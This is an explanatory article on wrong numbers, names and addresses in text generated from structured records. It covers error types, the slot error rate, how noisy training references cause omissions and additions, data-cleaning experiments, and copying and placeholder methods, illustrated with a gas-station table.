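# Wrong numbers and names in text generated from structured data

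## Turning records into sentences, and the ways a value can be wrong

Data-to-text generation is the task of expressing structured data, such as a table, a database row or a set of facts, in sentences. *Robust Data-to-text Generation with Pretrained Language Models* (Dušek, 2023) lists the task's main uses as weather and sports reports and the replies of voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa. A record is the structured data that a generator receives for one text. It consists of slots, which are named fields such as distance, and each slot holds a value, such as 2 miles. Modern generators are neural networks, which can produce a fluent, grammatical sentence in which one of the values is wrong, such as a different number, a different name or the address of another place.

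Here, "slot filling" means putting values into sentences. In work on dialogue systems, it more often means extracting values, such as a time or a city, from what a user has said.

### The Valero record

Eric, Krishnan and colleagues (2017), in *Key-Value Retrieval Networks for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, released 3,031 written dialogues between a driver and a car assistant, 1,000 of them about navigation and the rest about calendars and weather. They recruited 241 crowd workers to write both sides. Those playing the driver received a task, such as finding out the temperature in San Mateo. Those playing the assistant received the conversation so far and a table that the driver could not see, and had to use the table in their reply. The slots for navigation are a place's name, category, address and distance, and the traffic on the way. The researchers filled the tables by drawing values uniformly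 at random from lists of candidates, so the correct distance to a gas station is whatever the table contains, and general knowledge of the roads doesn't help.

Qin, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Entity-Consistent End-to-end Task-Oriented Dialogue System with KB Retriever*, print one of these tables. Two of its eight rows, without the traffic column, are enough to show most of what can go wrong:

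| Name | Type | Address | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valero | gas station | 200 Alester Ave | 2 miles |
| Stanford Childrens Health | hospital | 899 Ames Ct | 5 miles |

If the driver wants a gas station, the reply should express the Valero row, which has four slots. A correct reply is "Valero is a gas station at 200 Alester Ave, 2 miles away." A reference text is a text like this that a person writes for a record and researchers use to train or score a generator.

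Reference texts can be wrong too. *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation* (Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser, 2019) gives an example in which the record describes a riverside coffee shop called Cotto. One crowd worker's text placed the shop in the city centre and left out the price range.

### Inserting a value and predicting one

The older way to produce the Valero sentence is to use a template, a fixed sentence with blanks, such as "[name] is a [type] at [address], [distance] away." A program looks up the row and inserts each stored value into its blank. The address in the sentence can be wrong only if the database is wrong, the program fetched the wrong row, or someone put the wrong blank in the template. Qin and colleagues point out that conventional dialogue systems query the database explicitly and that the results typically belong to a single row. In *Semantically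 Conditioned LSTM-based Natural Language Generation for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Wen, Gašić and colleagues (2015) acknowledged that rule-based and template-based generators are robust, but found their stilted, repetitive sentences tedious and the approach hard to extend to large domains.

A neural generator has no blanks. It produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word, and at each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Qin and colleagues define the probability of a whole reply *Y*, given the dialogue so far *X* and the table *B*, as a product with one factor for each of its *n* tokens. Written out, with *w*₁ as the first token, *w*₂ as the second and so on, it is

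$$P(Y \mid X, B) = P(w_1 \mid X, B)\cdot P(w_2 \mid w_1, X, B)\cdots P(w_n \mid w_1, \dots, w_{n-1}, X, B)$$

Suppose the output so far is "Valero is located at". Both "200" and "899" begin an address in the table, so both can receive substantial probability, and no term in the product checks which row an address belongs to. If "899" comes out, it joins the context for the next step, where "Ames Ct" is now the likely continuation. The generator does not normally go back. *Diffusion Language Models* (2026), a comparison of this procedure with an alternative to it, describes the difficulty of revisiting earlier tokens as a limitation of left-to-right generation in general, and that includes most large language models. (Copy mechanisms, which output items taken directly from the input, and delexicalisation, which has the model produce placeholders for a program to fill, both bring neural generation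 closer to a template.)

Template systems keep a good reputation for this reason. *Natural Language Generation* (2025), an overview of the field, still rates classical rules and templates as the most reliable choice for standalone text because they do not hallucinate, meaning they do not produce output that the input does not support. That claim is a little too general. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems* (2025), a language model wrote the rules, and human annotators still found hallucinations in the output, from misspelt names to unsupported facts. The system produced fewer unsupported facts than a fine-tuned neural model but more than a prompted large language model. The researchers suspected errors in the rules and in the model-written example texts behind them. Templates therefore seem to be safe because they insert stored values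 into wording that someone has checked, and unchecked rules lose some of that safety.

In November 2018 Ehud Reiter, who works on language generation at the University of Aberdeen, wrote a blog post about a conference where hallucination in neural systems had come up several times. His example came from the E2E Challenge, a competition in generating restaurant descriptions. The record had three slots: name (Cotto), type (coffee shop) and location (near The Bakers). One system added a low price range, which was not in the record. A second described Cotto only as "a place", and a third described it as a pub.

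Reiter said that in text conveying important medical, financial or engineering information, invented or incorrect content is completely unacceptable and leaving out important information is very undesirable. He thought the same of many consumer applications, because a customer who goes to Cotto expecting low prices will be unhappy to find high ones. He also noted that rule-based systems have much less of this problem.

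Three outputs picked as illustrations show that these errors occur, but not how often. Slides by Dušek (2026), *How (Not) to Find Errors in LLM Outputs*, include two other entries from the same competition that got the Cotto record right. The systems are also long obsolete. Reiter (2024), in *In 2019 LM output was fluent but not trustworthy*, judged the content of GPT-4's texts much better than that of a typical academic system from 2019, but still not good enough to use without human checking where accuracy matters. In June 2026, Dušek judged that large language models had made data-to-text generation much better but were still not perfect, and that their errors had become more subtle.

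### Kinds of error

The Valero record can go wrong in at least five ways.

| Error | Faulty sentence | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | "Valero is a gas station at 200 Alester Ave, 4 miles away." | The distance is 2 miles. |
| Wrong-row value | "Valero is located at 899 Ames Ct." | The address belongs to the hospital. |
| Omission | "Valero is a gas station at 200 Alester Ave." | The distance is missing. |
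| Addition | "Valero is a gas station at 200 Alester Ave, 2 miles away, and is open all night." | The record has no opening hours. |
| Wrong comparison | "The hospital, 5 miles away, is closer than Valero, 2 miles away." | Both distances are right and the conclusion is false. |

The wrong-row sentence is an example from Qin and colleagues. Like the 4-mile sentence, it contains a value error, but this one is harder to catch because "899 Ames Ct" is in the table. A check that only looks for each value somewhere in the data will miss the error. It will also miss the wrong comparison, where the values are correct but the reasoning from them is not. Onderková and Dušek, in *Checking for Implicit Assumptions in Data-to-text Generation*, single out these deeper inferences as a place where systems based on large language models still produce inaccuracies.

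Whether an omission is an error depends on the task. If a driver asks only for an address, the reply can leave out the distance.

Much of the literature sorts errors into broader categories. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, call a hallucination intrinsic if the output contradicts the source and extrinsic if the source neither supports nor contradicts it. Their example is a record for the Pickwick Hotel with a moderate price range. A text that gives it a high price range is intrinsically wrong, while one that places it in San Diego is extrinsic, because the record doesn't give a city. Under this scheme, the 4-mile sentence, the hospital's address and the false comparison are intrinsic errors, while "open all night" is extrinsic and may be true.

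This split leaves out omission, as van Deemter (2024) observed in *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*. He proposed asking instead whether the text follows from the record and whether the record follows from the text. If both hold, the two match. If only the first holds, the text is too weak, which is omission. If only the second holds, the text is too strong, which is addition. If neither holds, the text either contradicts the record or is logically independent of it. For example, "Valero is a gas station that is open all night" is independent because it adds opening hours and drops the address and distance. Ji and colleagues' scheme would label it only as extrinsic.

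Van Deemter's scheme is tidier, but applying it to real records takes some background knowledge. "Valero is located at 899 Ames Ct" contradicts the table only if we assume that a gas station has just one address. People make that assumption without noticing, but an automatic checker needs a source for it.

Both schemes measure faithfulness, which is how well a text agrees with its record, whether or not the record is true. If Valero has moved and nobody has updated the database, a sentence with the old address is faithful but false. Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025), in *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, reviewed 64 human evaluations of hallucination and found that faithfulness to the input was by far the most common criterion. Only seven papers compared outputs with outside knowledge. Definitions also vary between papers. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark for large language models, redefines an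 extrinsic hallucination as one inconsistent with the model's training data, which is different from a missing slot in a record.

*Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026) uses a language model to mark errors as "incorrect fact", "not checkable", "misleading" or "other". The first two labels correspond to the older categories of intrinsic and extrinsic errors.

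The "misleading" label covers statements that are literally true. Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, cites a basketball report in which Marc Gasol scored 18 points to lead the Grizzlies and Isaiah Thomas "added" 15. Thomas did score 15, but for the other team. Reiter would count any statement that leads the reader to a false belief as a hallucination. That seems right when the reader is a driver or a patient, but it makes annotation harder. Vague words are even harder to annotate. Reiter asks whether it is wrong to describe a tourist attraction 10 km away as close, and the same question applies to "Valero is close by" when the Valero is 2 miles away.

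### The slot error rate

For records made of slots, researchers often reduce these errors to one number, the slot error rate (SER). Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser define it as

$$\mathrm{SER}=\frac{\#\text{added}+\#\text{missing}+\#\text{wrong value}}{\#\text{slots}}$$

where the denominator is the number of slots in the record. The sentence "Valero is a gas station at 200 Alester Ave, 4 miles away" adds nothing, omits nothing and has one wrong value out of four, so its SER is 1/4, or 25%. The city-centre text for Cotto has one missing slot and one wrong value against a record of seven slots, which gives 2/7, or about 29%. Additions raise the numerator and leave the denominator alone, so a sufficiently inventive text can score above 100%.

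SER depends on which slots the text had to express. If all four were required, "Valero is located at 899 Ames Ct" has one wrong value and two missing slots, so its SER is 75%. If the driver needed only the name and address, its SER is 50%. The false comparison between Valero and the hospital has an SER of 0% because every slot in it has the correct value.

Papers also use different formulas. Wen and colleagues divided the number of missing and redundant slots by the total number of slots. Their formula had no term for wrong values, which made sense because their generator produced placeholders for most values. A count like this, applied to finished sentences, gives the 4-mile sentence a perfect score as long as it detects some distance there.

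SER also doesn't show which kinds of error a system makes. Dušek and colleagues tested two neural generators on restaurant records, counting errors with a script that matched text patterns. A basic version of TGen had an SER of 15.94%, nearly all of it from missing slots, with wrong values in 0.11% of slots. SC-LSTM had an SER of 31.51%, with wrong values in 9.79% of slots. Its SER was about twice TGen's, but its rate of wrong values was roughly 90 times as high.

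The formula also counts every wrong value equally. In an otherwise correct four-slot sentence, "3 miles" in place of "2 miles" counts as a 25% error, and so does an address that sends a driver with an empty tank to a children's hospital. Reiter argues that a system with more errors can be preferable if fewer of them do damage.

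## What training teaches a model about values

A neural generator learns from pairs of records and reference texts. At each step of training, it predicts the next token of the reference, and the lower the probability it gives to the token that actually comes next, the higher the penalty. For a record *B* and a reference text with tokens *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, the total penalty is

$$L=-\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log P(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1},B)$$

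*L* is the negative log-likelihood of the reference text, or log loss. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the average of *L* over all the references.

### One token in twelve

The sentence "Valero is a gas station at 200 Alester Ave, 2 miles away" has 12 tokens, counting each word or number as one and ignoring punctuation. Only "2" gives the distance. Suppose a model gives "2" a probability of 0.45, "5" (the hospital's distance) 0.40, and each of the other eleven tokens in the sentence 0.95. Using natural logarithms, the loss is 0.80 for "2" and 0.05 for each other token. The total is 1.36, or 0.11 per token. A model that gave every token a probability of 0.89 would have the same average loss, so by this measure the model looks well trained.

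If the probabilities of the two distances are swapped, so that "2" has 0.40 and "5" has 0.45, a generator that always outputs the most probable token will write "5 miles away", which is a value from the wrong row. The loss rises by log(0.45/0.40), or 0.12, which is 0.01 per token. Lowering the probability of "away" from 0.90 to 0.80 would raise the loss by the same amount without changing the output.

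The loss also doesn't depend on how the remaining probability is divided among the other tokens. If "2" has probability 0.45, the loss is 0.80 whether the other 0.55 is spread thinly over fifty other distances or is all on "5". The most probable distance is right in the first case but wrong in the second. A generator that samples tokens in proportion to their probability would write "5 miles" 40% of the time even before the swap.

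The objective can still teach a model the right value. If every reference states the correct distance, the loss is lowest when the model gives "2" a probability of 1. Training also pushes harder on an uncertain token than on one the model already predicts well. But a low average loss is weak evidence that the values are right.

Flores and Cohan (2024), in *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, measured a similar dilution in text summarisation and simplification. They compared reference texts with and without unsupported names, dates or numbers. After one pass through the training data, the average losses of the two groups differed by only 0.006 to 0.214 across five datasets. The difference was usually much larger on the names and numbers alone. In flawed references from a set of medical reviews, unsupported items had an average loss of 1.59 and supported ones 0.33, while all other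 tokens averaged 0.67. Those other tokens are far more numerous, so they account for most of the total loss. In one dataset of news summaries, however, the supported items had the higher loss, so a high loss on a value isn't a reliable sign that the value is wrong.

### When references disagree with their records

Kang and Hashimoto (2020) explain in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation* that minimising the log loss amounts to matching the distribution of the references, including their mistakes. If nine out of ten references for a 2-mile record say "2 miles" and one says "3 miles", the loss is lowest when the model gives "2" a probability of 0.9 and "3" a probability of 0.1. Giving any reference a probability of zero would make the loss infinite, so training can't disregard a bad example.

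Kang and Hashimoto give the example of a headline saying that Microsoft was making a software upgrade available to businesses on Thursday. The text from which the model had to produce the headline mentions no day. To predict this headline well, a model has to give weekdays some probability even when the input contains none, and it will then produce unsupported weekdays for other articles. Kang and Hashimoto classified 300 headlines from the same dataset by hand and found that 35% required facts that were not in the input. Flores and Cohan found the same pattern in the medical reviews, where some references stated how recent the evidence was although the input gave no date. The fine-tuned models reproduced this phrase with incorrect dates.

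The damage should depend on how the errors are distributed. In the nine-to-one example, a generator that picks the most probable token still writes "2 miles", because the correct references outnumber the wrong one. Scattered mistakes may therefore do less harm than a mistake that many references share, such as adding a date or leaving out a slot. But choosing the most probable output doesn't always prevent errors. Kang and Hashimoto give a toy example in which a model too simple to represent both the valid and the invalid data gives the highest probability to an output between the two, where there is hardly any data.

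### Cleaning the restaurant data

The E2E dataset, from the restaurant competition that Reiter wrote about, allows a direct test. Crowd workers wrote roughly eight texts for each record, and many of these texts left out slots or added information. Dušek and colleagues measured a slot error rate (SER) of 17.69% in the 42,061 training references.

The researchers cleaned the data by changing the records to match the texts. A script searched each text for phrases that express a slot and built a new record from what it found. For the text that placed Cotto in the city centre and left out its price, the script changed the area in the record from riverside to city centre and deleted the price range. The script made some mistakes. The researchers checked 200 of the cleaned training examples by hand and found an SER of 4.2%. They also removed training examples that overlapped with the test set, which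 left 33,525 references.

They then trained TGen on the original and the cleaned data, with and without a reranker that picks the candidate output whose slots best match the record. They did the same with SC-LSTM, which uses a learned gate to control which parts of the record it expresses. The results below are percentages of slots on the original test set, averaged over five training runs.

| System | Training data | Added | Missing | Wrong value | SER |
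|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TGen, no reranker | Original | 0.06 | 15.77 | 0.11 | 15.94 |
| TGen, no reranker | Cleaned | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.97 |
| TGen with reranker | Original | 0.14 | 4.11 | 0.03 | 4.27 |
| TGen with reranker | Cleaned | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| SC-LSTM | Original | 2.79 | 18.90 | 9.79 | 31.51 |
| SC-LSTM | Cleaned | 3.85 | 17.39 | 8.12 | 29.37 |

Cleaning reduced TGen's SER by 94% without the reranker and by 97% with it. Cleaning also helped more than the reranker did. TGen's SER was 0.97% on cleaned data without the reranker, compared with 4.27% on the original data with it. SC-LSTM barely improved, so clean references are not enough for every architecture. Dušek and colleagues suspect that it needs placeholders for more of the values than this dataset provided.

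Matching each text with its own record also raised the number of distinct training records from 4,862 to 8,362, so the cleaned data were more varied as well as more accurate. Dušek and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to accuracy, partly because SER also fell on a cleaned and more varied test set, from 10.31% to 1.72% without the reranker. But training on varied records should itself help with varied test records, so this result doesn't fully separate the two effects. They left that to future work.

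Nearly all of the improvement came from fewer omissions. Without the reranker, TGen's missing slots fell from 15.77% to 0.56%, while its wrong values rose from 0.11% to 0.21%, or from about five to nine slots out of 4,352. That rise is too small to mean much, but cleaning did not reduce wrong values in this setting. When the researchers corrected the records only for slots that the texts had left out, the SER fell to 2.61%. When they corrected them only for added information, it was still 13.09%. They also read 100 outputs of TGen with its reranker for each version of the training data and found missing slots but no wrong values.

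One likely reason is that most E2E slots have a small, closed set of values. A restaurant's area is either riverside or city centre, for example, and there are only a handful of price ranges and ratings. With tens of thousands of training texts, a model sees most of these values many times and can learn how to express them. An address such as 200 Alester Ave may appear in training a few times or never, and the Valero table has seven other rows that a model could confuse it with. TGen's 0.11% is therefore a poor guide to how often models get addresses and distances wrong. The experiment did not test this explanation, and SC-LSTM got 8% to 10% of slots wrong on the same data, so a closed set of values is not enough to prevent errors.

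### Learning to correct the records

A script of this kind needs hand-written patterns for each domain. In *A Simple Recipe towards Reducing Hallucination in Neural Surface Realisation*, Nie, Yao and colleagues (2019) replaced it with a language-understanding model that works out the record from a text. For each slot, the model scores every possible value against the text, plus a "none" option for slots the text doesn't mention, and picks the option with the highest score.

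But this model also has to learn from the noisy pairs. Nie and colleagues first trained it on all of them and had it produce a new record for every text. They kept the 40% of records in which it was most confident, dropped slots with below-average confidence, and trained the model further on what remained. After five rounds, they used it to rewrite the records for the whole training set. Measured by a separate rule-based checker, the share of training pairs with a missing or conflicting slot fell from 35.50% to 16.31%.

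They then trained a basic generator with a copy mechanism on the rewritten data. The share of its test outputs with at least one missing or conflicting slot fell to 2.07%, or 13 of 630. This is a share of whole texts, so it isn't comparable with an SER. The paper gives the figure before cleaning as 69.37%, but the count printed beside it, 374 of 630, is 59%. Without the repeated rounds, the error rate was 28.89%, so by either starting figure, somewhat less than half of the improvement came from retraining the language-understanding model on its own high-confidence predictions. Hand-written rules did slightly better, at 1.75%.

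Human annotators again found mostly omissions. They marked missed slots in 50.65% of cases before cleaning and 3.36% after, and contradicted values in 0.65% before and 0% after. A competing system called Slug2Slug had contradictions in 5.66% of cases. Its developers had cleaned their training data only by deleting slots that the text did not express. Nie and colleagues attribute its contradictions to the texts with wrong or extra values that remained. This explanation is plausible, and it is one of the few links between bad references and wrong values specifically. But Slug2Slug also differed in architecture, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

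The method can remove numbers from records. In one example, the record listed a price range of 20–25 and the text described "average prices". The model changed the range to "moderate", which made the record consistent with the text, but a generator trained on such pairs doesn't learn from them whether 20–25 is moderate. Nie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and also expect the method to fail on much noisier data.

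### Adding noise to clean references

In *Tackling Hallucinations in Neural Chart Summarization*, Obaid ul Islam, Škrjanec and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of adding errors to training data as well as removing them. To add errors, they started with a hand-crafted dataset of charts and summaries that contained no hallucinations, used the language model GPT-2 to write unsupported sentences, and inserted these at random places in the summaries. They fine-tuned one copy of the language model T5 on the original data and another on the noisy version. In 50 outputs from each, they found no hallucinations from the first copy and 27 from the second.

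This is the most direct evidence that bad references cause bad output, because the researchers controlled the noise. However, the noise was crude, and 43 of the 50 outputs from the noisy model were also repetitive. All 27 hallucinations were extrinsic, meaning that they added information rather than contradicting the data, so the experiment provides little evidence about errors such as writing "5 miles" when the data has 2.

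The same researchers also filtered a real dataset of chart summaries. They used an entailment model, a classifier that judges whether one text follows from another, to delete sentences that the chart did not support. After filtering, human raters judged that the numbers and values came from the chart in 76% of outputs, up from 56%. Some of that gain may come from brevity, since 28% of the summaries from the model trained on filtered data were a single sentence, and a shorter summary has fewer values to get wrong.

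### Biographies and Wikipedia tables

Many datasets pair records with texts that were not written to describe them. WikiBio, a large collection of biographies, uses the information box of a Wikipedia article as the record and the article's first sentence as the reference. In *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019) asked three crowd workers to judge each pair in a sample. By majority vote, 62% of the references contained information that could not be inferred from the record. Agreement between workers was only fair (a kappa of 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), because they sometimes differed on what a reader could reasonably infer.

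In one pair of table and reference text, the table gives Michael Dahlquist's dates, birthplace, occupation and instrument. The text adds that he drummed in the Seattle band Silkworm. No system could get "Silkworm" from that table, but a model trained on many such sentences can learn to include a band name.

Models do not always add as much unsupported information as the texts they are trained on. Dhingra and colleagues asked workers to choose the better of two descriptions and to count unsupported information against a text. Their best neural model scored 0.40 on a scale derived from those choices, while the references scored 0.20. This fits the idea that the most probable output leaves out some of the one-off details in the training data, although the workers were also judging naturalness and informativeness.

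In *ToTTo*, Parikh, Wang and colleagues (2020) tried to remove unsupported claims from the training text. They collected Wikipedia tables with sentences that seemed to be about them. Annotators highlighted the table cells that supported each sentence, deleted every unsupported phrase, and replaced pronouns and other unclear references with names. Other annotators then corrected the grammar. In a sentence about the sprinter Gabriele Becker, annotators deleted the opening clause about a German under-23 title, which was not in the table, and replaced "she" with her name. The deletions shortened sentences from 26.6 tokens to 15.9 on average, a rough indication of how much unsupported material the originals contained. The training set has 120,761 examples, and a generator receives the highlighted cells along with the table, so its input specifies which facts to mention.

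Clean references did not make the output reliable. Human judges found 93.6% of the references faithful, but only 76.2% of the sentences from the better of two neural models. One output gave the 1956 motorcycle grand prix season eight races instead of six. Another described a 17–6 defeat for the Western Province rugby team as a win. These models are from 2020, but the problem persists. *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation* (2026) still uses ToTTo to study unfaithful output, and recommends checking such output against the table as well as the reference.

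Some of ToTTo's errors come from the input. Getting the number of races right requires counting rows, but the model that wrote "eight" had seen only the highlighted cells and their headers. In another example, a model given the highlighted cells and the page title correctly named the actor in a film as Pillarella, but it wrote "Harris" when the title was left out. *Improving Factual Accuracy of Neural Table-to-Text Output by Addressing Input Problems in ToTTo* (2024) addressed this cause by correcting the input tables and keeping the references unchanged.

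### Learned word associations

"Harris" is a reasonable guess at the kind of word that belongs in the sentence. Dušek and colleagues describe this second cause of errors as over-reliance on language priors, or memorising which words go together. It can occur even when every reference is correct. The values in the car-assistant tables are random, but in any finite training set "Valero" will happen to appear with some distances, perhaps "5 miles", more often than others. A model can lower its loss a little by learning that association, which will then compete with the record when the model is given a new table.

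*SCOPE* (Duong, Le Bronnec et al., 2025) gives a medical example in which the record says that a man with pneumonia received antibiotics, and the text says amoxicillin. Amoxicillin is a common antibiotic for pneumonia, so the word fits, but the record doesn't name the drug. To produce realistic errors for training, the researchers had a fine-tuned model write from the record and, at random steps, took the next token from a pretrained model that couldn't see the record. The resulting texts were fluent, but they contradicted the record in some places and added to it in others. This shows that word associations can produce such errors, but not how often they cause the errors that models make on their own.

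Ji and colleagues list other causes of error that would remain even with clean references. A model may attend to the wrong part of the input and mix up two similar entities, which would naturally explain the hospital's address in the Valero sentence. Another cause is exposure bias, a mismatch between training and use. In training, the model always continues a correct text, but in use it continues its own output, including any mistakes. Once it has written "Valero is located at 899", it has to continue a kind of sentence that accurate references never contain.

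In experiments by Obaid ul Islam and colleagues, missing context seems to have contributed much more to contradictions in generated text than the layout of the input did. They had suspected the layout because one chart format listed all the numbers before their labels, but their results support this only modestly. On the smaller of their two datasets, adding the missing chart title cut an automatic contradiction score from 67.8 to 23.5, and switching to their own format, with each number next to its label, brought it only to 22.3.

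The experiments therefore give much stronger evidence that bad references cause omissions (in the restaurant data) and additions (in the chart data) than that they cause wrong values. ToTTo shows that a good deal of unfaithful output remains when the references are mostly clean, but it doesn't show whether the cause is word associations, attention to the wrong cell, or missing input. To separate these causes, researchers would need a dataset with accurate references and open-ended values, in which they vary how often particular values occur together.

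### Fine-tuning data for large language models

Bad references may still matter for large language models, even though these models write fluently before fine-tuning. Duong and colleagues report that models fine-tuned on a specific domain still often add information or make errors. *Impact of Model Size on Fine-tuned LLM Performance in Data-to-Text Generation* (2024) found that T5, BLOOM and Llama 2 models all scored lower on examples where the reference diverged more from the record. This result is hard to interpret because some of the scores measure similarity to the reference, so even a perfectly faithful text will score badly against a reference full of extra facts.

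A cleaner comparison comes from a related task, turning questions into database queries. In *Know Your Context Bank* (2026), a model fine-tuned on a cleaned dataset beat one fine-tuned on a random subset of the same size after each of four passes through the data. Matching the sizes matters because cleaning usually shrinks a dataset. A model trained on a set that kept every defective example did worse still. However, the gaps were only 1.2 to 3 times the measured noise, each condition had only one training run, and language models decided which examples were defective.

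Correct references may not always be the best to train on. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) found that fine-tuning on verified factual text reduced hallucinations less than fine-tuning on text the model had generated and judged factual. One concern behind the study was that correct but unfamiliar facts might teach a model to state things it doesn't know. But the study dealt with facts about the world, which a model has some knowledge of. A model has no prior knowledge of a randomly chosen distance to a gas station, so its judgement of that number is useful only if it checks the text against the record.

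## Copying values, placeholders and choosing the right row

A model can avoid misspelling an address such as "200 Alester Ave" by not writing it token by token. Instead, it can write a placeholder for a program to fill in, or point to a table cell for the program to copy. Both methods bring the stored value into the sentence unchanged, but that value can still come from the wrong row.

### Writing placeholders

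Delexicalisation replaces the values in the training data with placeholders. "Valero is at 200 Alester Ave" becomes "[poi] is at [address]", where "poi" is short for point of interest. The model learns from these texts and writes in the same form, and a program then replaces each placeholder with a stored value.

Delexicalisation helps most with rare values. A model can learn almost nothing from an address that occurs once in the training data. Delexicalisation replaces every address with the same placeholder, which occurs thousands of times.

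To make these training texts, a program has to find the record's values in the references, which may word them differently. In *Handling Rare Items in Data-to-Text Generation*, Shimorina and Gardent (2018) give the example of a text that calls Barack Obama the former President of the United States. In the E2E restaurant data, the matching worked perfectly for the two slots they replaced, the restaurant's name and the name of a nearby place. It missed some values in WebNLG, a dataset that pairs sentences with facts about people, buildings, food and other topics. For example, one side may have "USA" and the other "the United States of America". Any value the program misses stays in the text as ordinary words, so the model still has to learn it.

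The filled-in sentence also has to be grammatical. Some tables in the in-car dataset store a distance as "1 miles", so "[distance] away" becomes "1 miles away". Eric and colleagues' model for that dataset produced the phrase "with your jon" in a reply to a driver about a dinner. The words "with your" suit a value such as "sister" but not a name. *Global-to-local Memory Pointer Networks for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Wu, Socher and Xiong, 2019) includes the weather output "it will not be drizzle in redwood_city weekend", where the wording around the first placeholder needed an adjective. Languages with case endings make this much harder. Prague is "Praha" in Czech, but "in Prague" is "v Praze", so the program has to inflect the name before inserting it.

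For the Valero question, however, the serious problem is that the table contains eight addresses. The wording "[poi] is at [address]" fits both the gas station and the hospital. If a later step fills the two placeholders separately, it can give Valero another place's address, as in "Valero is at 899 Ames Ct".

*Robust Task-Oriented Dialogue Generation with Contrastive Pre-training and Adversarial Filtering* (2022) describes a system in which GPT-2 writes the reply with placeholders and a separate classifier, based on BERT, picks a value for each one. The classifier's input is the conversation and the reply up to that point, with earlier placeholders still unfilled. When it picks the address, the reply so far is "[poi] is at" rather than "Valero is at", so it has to infer the place from the conversation a second time.

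Numbered placeholders can distinguish several entities of the same type. *Learning to Memorize in Neural Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (Wu, 2019) used placeholders such as [name-1] and [address-1] in simulated restaurant dialogues, with models that select a reply from a list. With placeholders, the better model's accuracy rose from 57.2% to 100% when users asked for a restaurant's address or phone number, and from 72.0% to 99.4% on full dialogues with values that had not occurred in training. This was an easy test, because the simulated replies follow fixed patterns and one reply with placeholders works for every restaurant.

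Placeholders also hide information that a model could use. Wu points out that someone asking for a French restaurant may expect a fairly expensive meal, which a model can't infer from "[cuisine-1]". Numbering the placeholders doesn't prevent a model from writing "[poi-1] is at [address-2]".

### Names that were not in the training data

Wrong values were rare in the experiment on cleaning the restaurant data, possibly because the dataset has so few distinct values. Shimorina and Gardent's comparison of placeholders with copying helps test that explanation. They trained the same type of neural network with copying, with placeholders, with both and with neither.

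They also split each dataset in two ways. In the usual split, no complete record occurs in both the training and the test data, but individual names and facts can. In the harder split, four restaurant names occur only in the restaurant test data, and no WebNLG fact occurs in both the training and the test data. One person checked 40 restaurant texts and 44 WebNLG texts from each system. The table shows the percentage of slots with a wrong value for the restaurant data and the percentage of wrong items in the facts for WebNLG.

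| Method | Restaurants, usual split | Restaurants, new names | WebNLG, usual split | WebNLG, new facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 16.13 | 27.96 | 9.63 | 49.26 |
| Copying | 0 | 16.13 | 5.56 | 32.59 |
| Placeholders | 0 | 0 | 9.26 | 17.78 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 7.78 | 15.93 |

On the usual restaurant split, copying and placeholders both eliminated wrong values. With new names, however, the copying model got 16.13% of slots wrong. For example, one record described a coffee shop called Cocum near The Rice Boat. The model correctly copied "The Rice Boat" from its input, but instead of copying "Cocum" it called the coffee shop Fitzbillies, a name that occurs 2,371 times in the data.

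This test favours placeholders, because a new name and an old one both become the same placeholder. WebNLG is a fairer comparison, since its new facts can also combine familiar names in new ways. On those new facts, placeholders led to about half as many wrong values as copying, but on the usual split they led to more. The incomplete matching may explain why placeholders did not remove all the errors.

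Without copying or placeholders, the model's share of wrong values on WebNLG was five times as high on new facts as on the usual split. Shimorina and Gardent attribute this to the model memorising which facts go with which entity. Even on the usual split, when given a building's number of floors and completion date, the model wrote that the building had cost 120 million Australian dollars. A low error rate on familiar names is therefore weak evidence of how well a model will handle new ones.

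### The copy formula

A copy mechanism lets a model take its next token either from its vocabulary or from its input. In the version that Shimorina and Gardent used, the probability of the next token *y* is

$$P(y)=p_g\,P_{\text{vocab}}(y)+(1-p_g)\,P_{\text{att}}(y)$$

*P*<sub>vocab</sub> is the usual distribution over the vocabulary. *P*<sub>att</sub> comes from attention, which gives the input items weights that add up to 1. *P*<sub>att</sub>(*y*) is the total weight on all items identical to *y*. The model recalculates *p*<sub>g</sub>, a number between 0 and 1, at each step. Ideally it is close to 1 before a word such as "is" and close to 0 before an address. In the Cocum example it must have been too high, because Fitzbillies was not in the record and could only have come from the vocabulary.

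Suppose a model has written "Valero is located at", treats each address as a single token, and has neither address in its vocabulary. If *p*<sub>g</sub> is 0.1 and the attention weight is 0.5 on Valero's address and 0.4 on the hospital's, their probabilities are 0.45 and 0.36, and the model copies the right one. If the weights are swapped, it copies the hospital's address. The formula lets the model output an address it has never seen, but it contains no term for whether the address belongs to Valero.

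Repeated values can cause an error even when attention is strongest on the right cell. In the full table containing the Valero row, three other rows have a distance of 5 miles. Suppose the attention weight is 0.40 on Valero's "2 miles" and 0.15 on each "5 miles". Then *P*<sub>att</sub> is 0.40 for "2 miles" and 3 × 0.15 = 0.45 for "5 miles". Unless the vocabulary term makes up the difference, the model will write "5 miles".

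### Attention over the whole table

Eric and colleagues designed their key-value retrieval network to draw on a table without a separate database query. It works in four steps:

1. A program breaks the table into triples such as (Valero, address, 200 Alester Ave), up to 230 per table. The place and the slot name form the key, and the address is the value.
2. The model represents each key by a vector, which is the sum of the vectors for the place and for the slot name.
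3. Before each token, the model compares its current internal state with every key and gives each one a score.
4. It adds these scores to the list of scores for ordinary words, converts the whole list into probabilities, and outputs the most probable item.

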